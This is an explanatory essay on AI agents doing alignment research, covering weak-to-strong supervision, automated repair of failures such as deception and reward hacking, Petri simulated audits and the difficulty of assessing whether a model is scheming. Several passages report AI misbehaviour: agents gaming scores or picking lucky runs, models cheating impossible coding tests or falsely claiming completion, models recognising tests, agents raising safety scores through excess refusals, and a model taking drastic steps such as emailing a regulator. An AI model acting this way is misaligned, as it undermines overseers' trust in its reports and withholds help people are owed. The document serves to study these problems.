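
1. The researchers train a small model on a task, using the correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor, or teacher, and it gets 60% of the test questions right.
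2. The teacher labels a fresh set of examples and makes many mistakes. A much larger model, the student, trains on these labels and never sees the correct answers. It gets 75% right.
3. A second copy of the large model trains on the correct answers and gets 80% right. The researchers treat this as the best the large model can do.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the teacher and the fully supervised model that the student closes:

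PGR = (student score − weak supervisor score) / (fully supervised score − weak supervisor score)

In this example, PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 15/20 = 0.75. A student that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the fully supervised copy has a PGR of 1.

Burns and colleagues expect the student to do better than the labels it learned from because it is a large model that already knows a lot about the task from pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text. Without that knowledge, a student with unlimited training data ought to copy its teacher exactly, mistakes included, for a PGR of 0. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably also has some idea whether a piece of code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to show it which question to answer. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) builds a mathematical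 account on the same assumption.

How well this worked depended heavily on the task. Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the ChatGPT task, students usually recovered only about 10% of it, and almost never more than 20%. The ChatGPT result is the discouraging one because reward models are used to predict human preferences.

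Some simple changes helped. One rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Burns and colleagues also tried a small version of the plan in which each model helps to align the next. They used a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next larger one. The chain clearly helped on chess, helped a little on language tasks, and did not help on preferences.

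Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the analogy may make the problem look easier than it will be. First, a future model will have been trained on a great deal of text about how people think, so it could easily learn to predict what its human supervisor would say, including the supervisor's errors. Today's large models have had little training in predicting the errors of a particular small model. Second, today's large models saw many human-level answers to similar tasks in pretraining, so their knowledge may be easier to elicit than superhuman knowledge that no person ever wrote down.

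### Nine agents and 800 hours

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, an openly available model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion. The researchers chose models that are tiny by current standards so that an agent could train a student in under two hours and find out quickly whether an idea worked.

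The researchers prepared three tasks, each with two possible answers: which of two chat responses is better, whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. The agents developed their methods on the chat task, using training data from two collections of human preferences, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test used held-out examples from both, plus questions from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 to measure how well the student performed on unfamiliar material. Wen and colleagues left mathematics and code for later because on those tasks the agents kept finding ways to score well without using the teacher or the student's own knowledge.

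Each agent worked in its own sandbox with tools for training models and code for several older methods. It could propose an idea, write the code, train a student and send the student's predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and uploaded their code so the others could build on it.

Before the agents started, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. The simplest trained on the teacher's labels unchanged, and another used only the teacher's high-confidence labels. The best of the four methods had a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and 800 hours of combined work. This cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

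Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* wrongly reports these figures as success rates of 97% and 23%. If the teacher scored 60% and the fully supervised model 80%, as in the example above, a PGR of 0.97 would mean that the student scored 79.4%, and a PGR of 0.23 would mean that it scored 64.6%.

The comparison with the two researchers also somewhat favors the agents. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, had the older code to start from, and worked several times as many hours. Anthropic would probably defend the comparison on the grounds that a developer can add agents much more easily than researchers. But the result doesn't show that an agent is a better researcher than a person with the same time and freedom.

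### One of the methods, step by step

The agents called one of their methods EM posterior. It had a PGR of 0.78. The idea is to work out how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right before the student trains on it, by asking the student for a second opinion. For the chat task, it goes like this:

1. Show the untrained student two responses, A and B, and record how strongly it leans towards one of them. Repeat this with, say, three different wordings of the question and with the responses in both orders, which gives six readings.
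2. Note a few facts about the pair: how confident the teacher was, which way the student leaned on average, how much its six readings varied, and whether it agreed with the teacher.
3. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on pairs of each kind. Nobody has the correct answers, so the method looks for the error rates that best explain the teacher's labels, given the student's opinions.
4. Combine the two opinions into a probability that A is better.
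5. Train the student on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels.
6. The trained student now gives a better second opinion than the untrained one did. Use its predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, recompute the probabilities and train again. The method does this twice.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the student's readings suggest an 80% chance that A is better, but the teacher says B. On pairs of this kind, the teacher says B 70% of the time when B is better and 30% of the time when A is better. The probability that A is better is then

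(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

The method therefore favours A over the teacher's choice, B, but only weakly. If the teacher were right 95% of the time on such pairs, the same calculation would give A only a 17% chance, and the student would learn that B is better. "EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between guessing hidden values, here the correct answers, and refitting the model to those guesses.

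The method makes good use of two unreliable sources as long as they make different mistakes. If the student and the teacher are wrong about the same pair for the same reason, the method becomes more confident in the wrong answer. This could matter a good deal once people replace the teacher, because a model that has learned a common misconception from human text would agree with a person who shares it.

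Other methods the agents found also sort good labels from bad. Overlap Density, with a PGR of 0.75, uses the student's internal representations to find similar examples. It ranks an example higher when its label matches those of similar examples, then trains only on the top half. Wen and colleagues call this method "alien", meaning that people might not have thought of it, though *Trust Functions* (2026) independently treats weak-to-strong supervision as a problem of deciding which weak labels to trust. The researchers say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. This gives some support to Leike's claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it, although in this case the researchers had a score to help them.

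### Why different directions helped and a fixed workflow hurt

Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. It suggested that one agent use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and that another reweight the training data. A second team of nine agents got no suggestions. According to Anthropic, that team's PGR was still almost three times the researchers' 0.23, but well short of 0.97.

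The agents without directions soon all worked on much the same thing. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then measured the spread of the team's ideas with Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of the agents working in family *i*. If nine agents work in nine different families, *H* is about 3.2 bits. If they all work in the same one, *H* is 0. In the team without directions, entropy dropped quickly as the agents crowded into a few families, self-training among them. The assigned directions prevented this.

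All nine agents were copies of one model, so it isn't surprising that they had similar ideas when nobody steered them towards different ones. In a related test, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool also leaned heavily towards self-training, and agents working from it made much slower progress. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed. Agents with a fixed list kept using computing time on bad ideas that agents with only a vague direction could drop after the first discouraging result.

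The researchers also tried making agents follow a fixed workflow: propose an idea, write a plan, write the code, run a quick check, run the full training, analyse the results and repeat. This worked less well than no workflow, because different ideas need different tests. EM posterior, for instance, depends on the untrained student's judgements of the responses being useful. An agent that can choose its own steps can check this first with a small experiment and build the rest only if the judgements are useful, instead of having to build the whole method before finding out.

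Automatic search rules had a similar weakness. Some systems keep and modify the ideas that score well, without checking why the others failed. If an idea scores badly because the training run became unstable, such a system may abandon the whole direction. An agent can read the training log, fix the setting that caused the problem and run the experiment again.

These lessons are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The comparison of directions used one team of nine in each condition. Wen and colleagues describe the findings about workflows, idea pools and search rules as patterns from their development runs, and haven't confirmed them at full scale.

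### Results on other tasks and on a production model

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, even for the chat task. The agents could submit predictions to the server as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues say their test set was essentially a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Choosing the best of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. Suppose a method's true PGR is 0.80 and random variation between training runs typically moves the measured value by 0.05 either way. If an agent trains it 1,000 times and reports the best run, it will report about 0.96. Some agents did select lucky runs, and some gamed the scoring in other ways, but Anthropic says it detected and disqualified those entries.

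*AIRA_2* (2026) found a related problem in other research agents. When agents measure their progress on data they set aside themselves, their performance on the real test peaks early and then declines. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, got their scores from a server outside their sandboxes.

A better check is to test the methods on tasks that the agents didn't use to develop them. Anthropic applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and code, changing only their settings. The top method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics, so luck on the chat data can't explain all of its success. On code its PGR was 0.47, about double the human baseline, but more than half of the gap remained. The other method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics and lowered performance on code.

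Wen and colleagues think the second method failed because it relies heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which are much weaker on code than on mathematics. They also worried that the agents might accumulate tricks that suit only one dataset. Claude's ratings of the methods' complexity and counts of their lines of code suggest otherwise, because complexity rose with PGR at first, then levelled off while PGR kept rising. This is only mildly reassuring, since a simple method can also depend on a quirk of the data.

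Wen and colleagues tried EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and a set of preferences about how helpful chat responses are. The trial failed, with their best version improving the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The technical post identifies the method as EM posterior, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the best, so Anthropic has not reported a production trial of the method that did best on the small models. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless presents the result as the winning method losing its effect, and Anthropic's own summary also calls the tested method the most effective.

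The method may have failed on the production model because of how the researchers asked for its opinion. They asked only for a single-word choice between A and B, and the model's preferences came out too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that letting it reason before choosing might have worked better, but they haven't tested this. The failure on code looks similar, in that the method again needed an informative second opinion from the strong model and didn't get one. Nobody knows how informative a strong model's untrained opinion would be on the questions that matter most in alignment research.

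Working with small models may also have led the agents to the wrong ideas. Methods based on reinforcement learning, or on putting examples in the prompt, mostly failed because the student wasn't capable enough, and Wen and colleagues think these methods might do better on larger models. They recommend that future agents develop methods on several kinds of data at once and that people then test those methods on entirely new datasets. Ordinary tests on unfamiliar material weren't enough in their experiment, because some of the agents' shortcuts on mathematics and code also worked on that material. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines a related risk, that reward models may lose what they gained from a weak teacher when they are applied to a different set of preferences.

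Anthropic has published the code and data, so other groups could repeat the experiment, but no independent replication is known. People still have to judge how far such results generalise, and Bowkis and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of this early stage of automation.

### From finding methods to designing tests

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic adds that agents may not need much research taste, since they can try so many ideas that some will work. This is convincing where a score shows within hours which ideas were good. In this experiment, people had made the score meaningful by choosing the models and datasets and by balancing the coding examples so that a student couldn't guess from a problem's difficulty whether a program was correct.

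This bottleneck would matter less if agents could also design good evaluations. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this at Meta in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They asked a research agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks for other research agents and revise them over ten rounds. After each round, the agent received other models' results and an AI reviewer's criticism of the benchmark. The researchers then tested Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in the process, on the finished benchmarks. A lower score means a harder benchmark, which leaves more room to measure progress.

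Working alone, the agent produced a benchmark that was almost useless for telling strong models apart, because Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it. Li and colleagues then asked the agent for a benchmark on whether an author's reply to a peer reviewer resolves the reviewer's objection. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version the agent built from a one-sentence instruction and 65.9 on the version it built from a detailed specification and a selection of source material. On a second topic, recognising research ideas that have already failed, giving the agent detailed help lowered Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

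Detailed human direction seems to help, but the experiment was small. Each benchmark had ten tasks, and the agent worked alone in only one run, in which it also chose its own topic. The detailed instructions came with the source material, so either could account for the improvement. The study also mostly measured how difficult the benchmarks were, and a difficult benchmark can easily measure the wrong thing.

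Outside researchers also doubt that agents can do research without a ready-made score. Clubic reports that Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University co-wrote an August 2026 study in which agents failed to carry out open-ended research on their own. The agents gave up promising leads too early and neglected outside feedback. The study covered only two agent-written papers, and Kapoor and his co-authors acknowledge that its design involved some subjective choices. Still, its findings fit the contrast between Anthropic's chat task and less tidy problems.

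Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a solution could help train models on research tasks that people judge poorly, such as deciding which project is worth pursuing. If agents found a method that worked across many domains, people could act as the weak teachers, and the model could learn to judge research better than they do. But developers can calculate PGR only where they have the correct answers. For research judgement, they would have to choose a method by its results on other tasks and trust that it carries over. One of the two methods Anthropic checked did not carry over even from chat to code.

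## Agents that repair measured alignment failures

Some alignment failures are easier to score than research judgement. To find out whether a model lies under pressure, a researcher can run it on a public benchmark, a standard set of test cases, and get a number. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents several benchmarks for each of ten failures and had them look for training methods that raise the scores. The agents made progress on all ten. The study came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in August 2026, and the version on the company's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized" is the better description, because people had already built tests for every failure in the study:

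- Sycophancy: giving up the truth to agree with the user.
- Jailbreaks: complying with a harmful request that the user has disguised.
- Prompt injection: obeying an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output.
- Power seeking: taking covert or harmful actions for an advantage the model doesn't need.
- Deception: stating something the model knows to be false when someone puts pressure on it.
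- Hallucination: making claims that the given source does not support.
- Social bias: letting a person's demographic group shape what the model writes.
- Privacy violation: revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't.
- Reward hacking: exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants.
- Concealing uncertainty: answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance.

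### From literature survey to leaderboard

The agents worked on one failure at a time. For each, the researchers picked an openly available model with about two to seven billion parameters that still had plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the published methods and wrote each one up as a short recipe. Five research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

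1. Read the survey and the team's leaderboard, search the web, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper that explains the method and why it should work. The system freezes the paper before any results exist, so the agent can't adjust its reasoning to fit the outcome.
3. Submit the code for approval. One AI monitor checks that it uses no benchmark data and doesn't copy answers from the agent or any larger model. Another rejects the method if the code differs materially from the paper.
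4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip developers use to train models.
5. Hand the trained model to a separate evaluator, which returns only overall scores.
6. Post the result and the code for the other agents, then start again in a fresh session with notes on earlier attempts.

Without the ban on copying, an agent could write thousands of honest answers and train the small model to imitate them. Developers couldn't do this for a model more capable than any available teacher. A later check flagged 2.4% of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, but none of those that Chen and colleagues report.

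The agents' best method for reducing deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, records the model's answer to a neutral question and trains it to give the same answer under pressure. For example, Gemma answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra when asked neutrally. It may go along with a falsehood if the user offers a $200 tip for the answer they want to hear, or asks it to continue a text that puts the capital in Sydney.

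Training only on such examples could teach Gemma to contradict everything it reads. The method therefore adds pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the statement they contain is true. Gemma learns to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. Other examples teach it to keep following harmless instructions about format. The method closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score.

### Why one stubborn benchmark sets the score to zero

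For each benchmark *b*, Chen and colleagues calculate the share of the gap that a method closes:

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the agent trains it. The formula works like PGR, except that the optimum is a perfect score of 1.

Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the results. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 of the three gaps. The geometric mean is

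(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4)^(1/3) = 0.16^(1/3) ≈ 0.54.

If the third benchmark doesn't improve, the overall score is (0.8 × 0.5 × 0)^(1/3) = 0. An ordinary average would be 0.43. The overall score is also zero if any benchmark gets worse.

This is strict, but Chen and colleagues have good evidence for it. When they gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others, so the model got worse on one of them. A larger trial on jailbreaks had a similar result, and the agents there could also score well by making the model refuse more. On one benchmark, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected because the model refused too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted.

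A developer therefore needs several different tests for each failure before asking agents to repair it. People chose and checked the tests in this study, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark.

### Petri and what simulated audits can miss

Chen and colleagues also tested the repaired models with Petri, an open-source tool that uses one AI model to simulate situations for another. In an example from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), slightly simplified here, a researcher's short instruction tells an auditor model to pose as a partner at a wealth management firm who wants investment recommendations, and to leave a file showing that tomorrow's update will make the system favour high-risk investments for every client. The auditor then plays the partner, writes the file and makes up the result of every command that the target model runs. The auditor can also rewind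 the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception or self-preservation.

This takes minutes, while building a realistic test environment takes substantial engineering. The auditor can also follow up on whatever the target does. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current tool as a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute's red team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems. For the August study, the auditor invented new scenarios for each failure, and the judge rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10.

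A simulation is informative only if the target behaves as it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that a model that recognises a test may act more cautiously, which would make it look safer than it is. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how easily models can tell tests from real use. They showed a model one Petri transcript and one transcript of real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the Petri transcript about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 chose it 2% of the time. These results probably overstate the problem, since a model may not notice a test when nobody asks it to compare two transcripts.

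Audits that use contrived situations can also miss some problems and exaggerate others. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the target model criticise the auditor's moves so the auditor could make them more realistic. Sonnet 4.6 had refused to go along with harm in the ordinary audits, which made the harm explicit, but it went along with harm that built up gradually in routine work in the more realistic ones. GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behaviour in the realistic audits, because much of its bad behaviour in the ordinary ones had consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in situations that the realistic audits didn't create.

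Using real material makes audits more realistic. When Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code, the share of comparisons in which a judge took the audit for the real transcript rose from 4.6% to 32.8% on reward-hacking scenarios. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each audit from a real session. But realism can also make good scores harder to interpret. In the trials for Petri 2.0, the auditor introduced opportunities for misbehaviour later and less obviously, and some models overlooked them, so a good score may mean only that the model did not notice the opportunity.

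The scores also depend on the models that run the audit. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family, and advises using the scores mainly for comparisons. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that results can be sensitive to the context the auditor receives. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so its blind spots affected both the tests and the scores. Comparing a model before and after training is still useful because both versions had the same auditor and judge.

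### How well the repairs held up

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, and the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten failures. When they applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, those models improved too. The repaired models also did better in Petri audits on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length.

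These results are encouraging, but the held-out benchmarks test a fairly narrow kind of generalisation, because Chen and colleagues chose ones that involve the same cause of failure in a new setting. For example, the deception tests cover models that lie under pressure but not models that lie because they are instructed to, which is a different cause of failure.

Beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores also brought little or no further improvement in the audits. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5. A method from the middle of the leaderboard brought this down to 5.4, but the winning method scored 5.7, a difference that could be due to chance. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether the benefit levels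 off or just grows slowly. Training appeared to remove most of the deception problem on the benchmarks, but a good deal of it seemed to remain in the audits.

A repair is less useful if it makes the model worse at other things, so the evaluator also tested every model on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and following instructions. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on at least one of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. Suppose the original model follows the instructions in 70% of 200 prompts and the trained model does so in 60%. Their intervals are about 64% to 76% and 53% to 67%, which overlap, so the method passes despite the ten-point drop.

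The capability check could generally miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell after the repairs for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but all ten are hard to explain that way. The repair for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Anthropic's summary nevertheless describes the repairs as not degrading capabilities. Chen and colleagues write that their methods "largely" preserve capability and that the check only rules out a collapse.

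Repairing one failure can also cause another. To test for this, Chen and colleagues had agents spend a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, trying to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. These harms overlapped only partly with the ten failures above and included self-harm and child safety. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one, with little sign that reducing one harm made another worse.

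Keeping the models willing to help was a bigger problem. On the smaller model, the best acceptable method scored 21.61 out of 100 on a combined measure of improvement. Another method scored 48.02 but was rejected because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected attempts on this model, 69 were rejected for that reason. The agents could apparently make the model much safer by making it less helpful, but by the end of the week they hadn't found another way to improve it as much.

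### Agents against 28 researchers

To compare the agents with human researchers, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The research team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

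The researchers had no chance to run an experiment and fix what went wrong. This matters a lot because the score is a geometric mean, so a good idea scores zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. An idea also scores zero if it fails the capability check. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the check with a score above zero. An agent whose first attempt failed in one of these ways could read the results and try again.

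The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so lucky scores bias it upwards, as in the weak-to-strong experiment. The held-out benchmarks and the audits show that the improvements are real, but they don't remove this bias from the measured lead over the human ideas.

The agents' lead on deception looks especially large in Anthropic's summary, which compares the average of the agents' final results over several runs (85% of the gap closed) with the average of six researchers' proposals (20%). Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. That proposal shared the central idea of the agents' method, which was to train the model to give its own honest answers under pressure.

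Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents try many methods, and people refine the promising ones. They don't treat agents and researchers as direct competitors either. This arrangement makes financial sense because an agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents. They did about as well in 30 runs that began from a human proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas for jailbreaks didn't help either, because after about 20 methods their ideas were no more varied than those of other teams. In the weak-to-strong experiment, by contrast, different starting points helped a great deal.

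A plausible explanation is that researchers had already published good methods for these failures. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a known technique. On power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer better responses over worse ones. The agents mostly improved on approaches they had read about. Even the runs without a human proposal began with a survey of human research, so the result is not evidence that agents could work without human ideas.

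### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In all of these experiments, a strong model repaired much weaker ones. The plan for each model to help align the next requires weaker models to repair stronger ones, and Chen and colleagues ran an early trial of this. They had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had gone through some initial training with alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and Opus 4.8 scores 158, so the model being repaired was slightly stronger.

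Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together, and could create training data but not new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

Coming so close with so little data is impressive, but the scores cover only the ten failures. Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 5's solution was "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" is misleading, because the company's usual training has to produce good behaviour in many other situations. The paper leaves that figure out and compares the 2,400 examples with published training recipes for open models, which used about 300,000 and 1.4 million preference comparisons but also had broader aims.

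In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues used Petri as a final test that the agents hadn't optimised for. In this trial, Sonnet 5 optimised directly for the Petri score, so the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts. Opus 4.8 also nearly always recognised the less realistic transcript in the test by Ahlqvist and colleagues. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model show more awareness of being tested, but this doesn't rule out awareness that the model already had or didn't express.

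Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer would need to know this before repairing an early version of a model and then continuing to train it. The trial shows that a slightly weaker model can produce useful alignment training for its successor, but not that it can tell whether the successor is safe, which the plan also requires.

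### Starting from a single example of bad behaviour

An agent can improve a benchmark score only if somebody has built the benchmark. Chen and colleagues name new and rare failures as a weakness of their approach, and suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a failure into a realistic test. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had described an agent in March that does part of this. It works roughly as follows:

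1. A person or an auditing tool supplies one example of bad behaviour, such as a model dropping a correct answer when the user objects.
2. The agent guesses what caused the failure and writes variations on the situation. For each variation, another tool generates 20 questions that should trigger the failure and 20 harmless ones that resemble them.
3. The agent looks at which questions made the model fail and uses this to choose further variations.
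4. It sets aside some unusual variations for testing and trains the model on others, mixed with ordinary training data.
5. It adjusts the mixture and the training settings after each attempt. The aim is a failure rate below 5%, with little loss of capability and as few wrong reactions to harmless questions as possible.

A3 therefore writes its own tests, while the agents in the August study got theirs from people. Those agents had more freedom in how they trained the model, which seems to have mattered. When Chen and colleagues allowed them only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 26.4% without that restriction. A3 also relies mainly on supervised fine-tuning, but the two studies used different models and tests, so their results can't be compared directly.

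Zhang and colleagues tested A3 on Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, and it reduced sycophancy, political bias and successful jailbreaks that combined several simple tricks. On an outside benchmark, sycophancy fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, and the score for political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%, with little change on two capability tests. A3 had less success with Llama 3.1, which lost general ability so easily that the agent made 85% of the training mixture ordinary data. Llama's sycophantic failures fell by only a little more than two percentage points.

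After training, Qwen's sycophancy rate was 5.3% on the unusual variations that A3 had set aside and 42.0% on the outside benchmark. Some difference is normal because the two tests use different questions. But an agent that writes both the training examples and the test can overlook the same situations in both, and its test won't reveal the omission.

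## Checking research that people cannot easily judge

A3 and the agents in the August study could compare benchmark scores, but no benchmark can show whether a developer's next model is safe to deploy. Someone has to judge that from the evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues fear that the assessment could be persuasive but wrong, even if no agent is scheming.

### How a convincing assessment can be wrong

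Their argument runs as follows:

1. Before a developer deploys Agent N+1, it needs a high and calibrated probability that the agent is not scheming.
2. Arriving at this figure involves hard-to-supervise tasks.
3. Agents learn these tasks from flawed human judgements. They will therefore make some mistakes that people approve of, and the people who review their work will miss many of the same mistakes.
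4. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Here the developer may deploy a misaligned model before anyone notices.
5. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them to.

Suppose research agents report that Agent 1 lied in 3 of 1,000 test conversations, and that a search of its internal activity found no sign of a hidden goal. Somebody has to decide how well a low rate of lying in tests predicts the behavior of a model that will run a company's servers. They also have to decide how much evidence the search adds to the conversations, since both could have missed the same thing. People also have to choose the research topics, and the assessment will leave out any kind of failure that nobody studies.

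The fourth step matters most because the errors would otherwise be an ordinary nuisance. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists recover well from bad judgement because they can test most hypotheses, while psychologists recover less well because their tests are less conclusive. But alignment researchers do get some feedback. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates in tests, and that Anthropic fixed most of this before release. The step still holds for failures that would be catastrophic the first time they appeared, and for models that behave well in every test people can build.

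One way to train agents for tasks that people can't easily judge is to train them on an easier task and hope the skill carries over. For example, a developer could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns to design a better one. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict bad measurements. The developer also can't check whether the skill carried over without judging the harder task. The alternative is scalable oversight, which also has difficulties with this kind of research.

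### Why reviewers may miss an agent's mistakes

Human alignment researchers make mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect an agent's mistakes to be harder to spot.

Bowkis and colleagues begin with optimisation pressure. Suppose a report contains 90 errors that reviewers usually notice and 10 that they usually overlook. If reviewers catch 90% of the noticeable errors and 10% of the others, they find 82 and miss 18. The developer then trains the agent on the reviewers' approval until it no longer makes noticeable errors. Its next report contains only the 10 errors that reviewers usually overlook, so they find one and miss nine. The report has improved, but a nearly clean review is now much weaker evidence of its quality. Bowkis and colleagues add that training could also make the remaining errors harder to notice, which could increase the number that reviewers miss.

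Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers don't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. Models can recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so an agent's writing could give a test away through details that a human reviewer would never check.

The amount of research also makes it hard to check. The agents in the August study wrote 1,601 short papers, which would take one person 40 working weeks to read at an hour each. Reviewers under that kind of pressure skim. An assessment that draws on hundreds of papers also has many more hidden connections between its sources, which is a concern because agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes.

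Finally, the arguments needed to align a very capable system may rely on concepts that people can't understand. This has not been a problem so far. Wen and colleagues found their agents' methods understandable, but they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. They suggest also training agents to make their work easy to understand. This would help, but a developer who rewards explanations for seeming clear is again training on human approval.

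Of these reasons, optimisation pressure has the most evidence behind it. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, a model trained on an AI judge's votes learned to impersonate the judge. Bowkis and colleagues also cite the developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Agents also leave a fuller record than human researchers do, including their failed attempts, so a reviewer can often trace a mistake, but only after suspecting one.

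### Ten favourable results with one shared assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is correct. Suppose a developer initially thinks Agent 1 is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Research agents run ten experiments on it, and all ten results are favourable. A safe model always gets a favourable result, and an unsafe one gets a favourable result half the time.

If the experiments are independent, an unsafe model has a 0.5¹⁰ chance of passing all ten, or 1 in 1,024. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Agent 1 is unsafe is then

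(0.5 × 0.5¹⁰) / (0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.1%.

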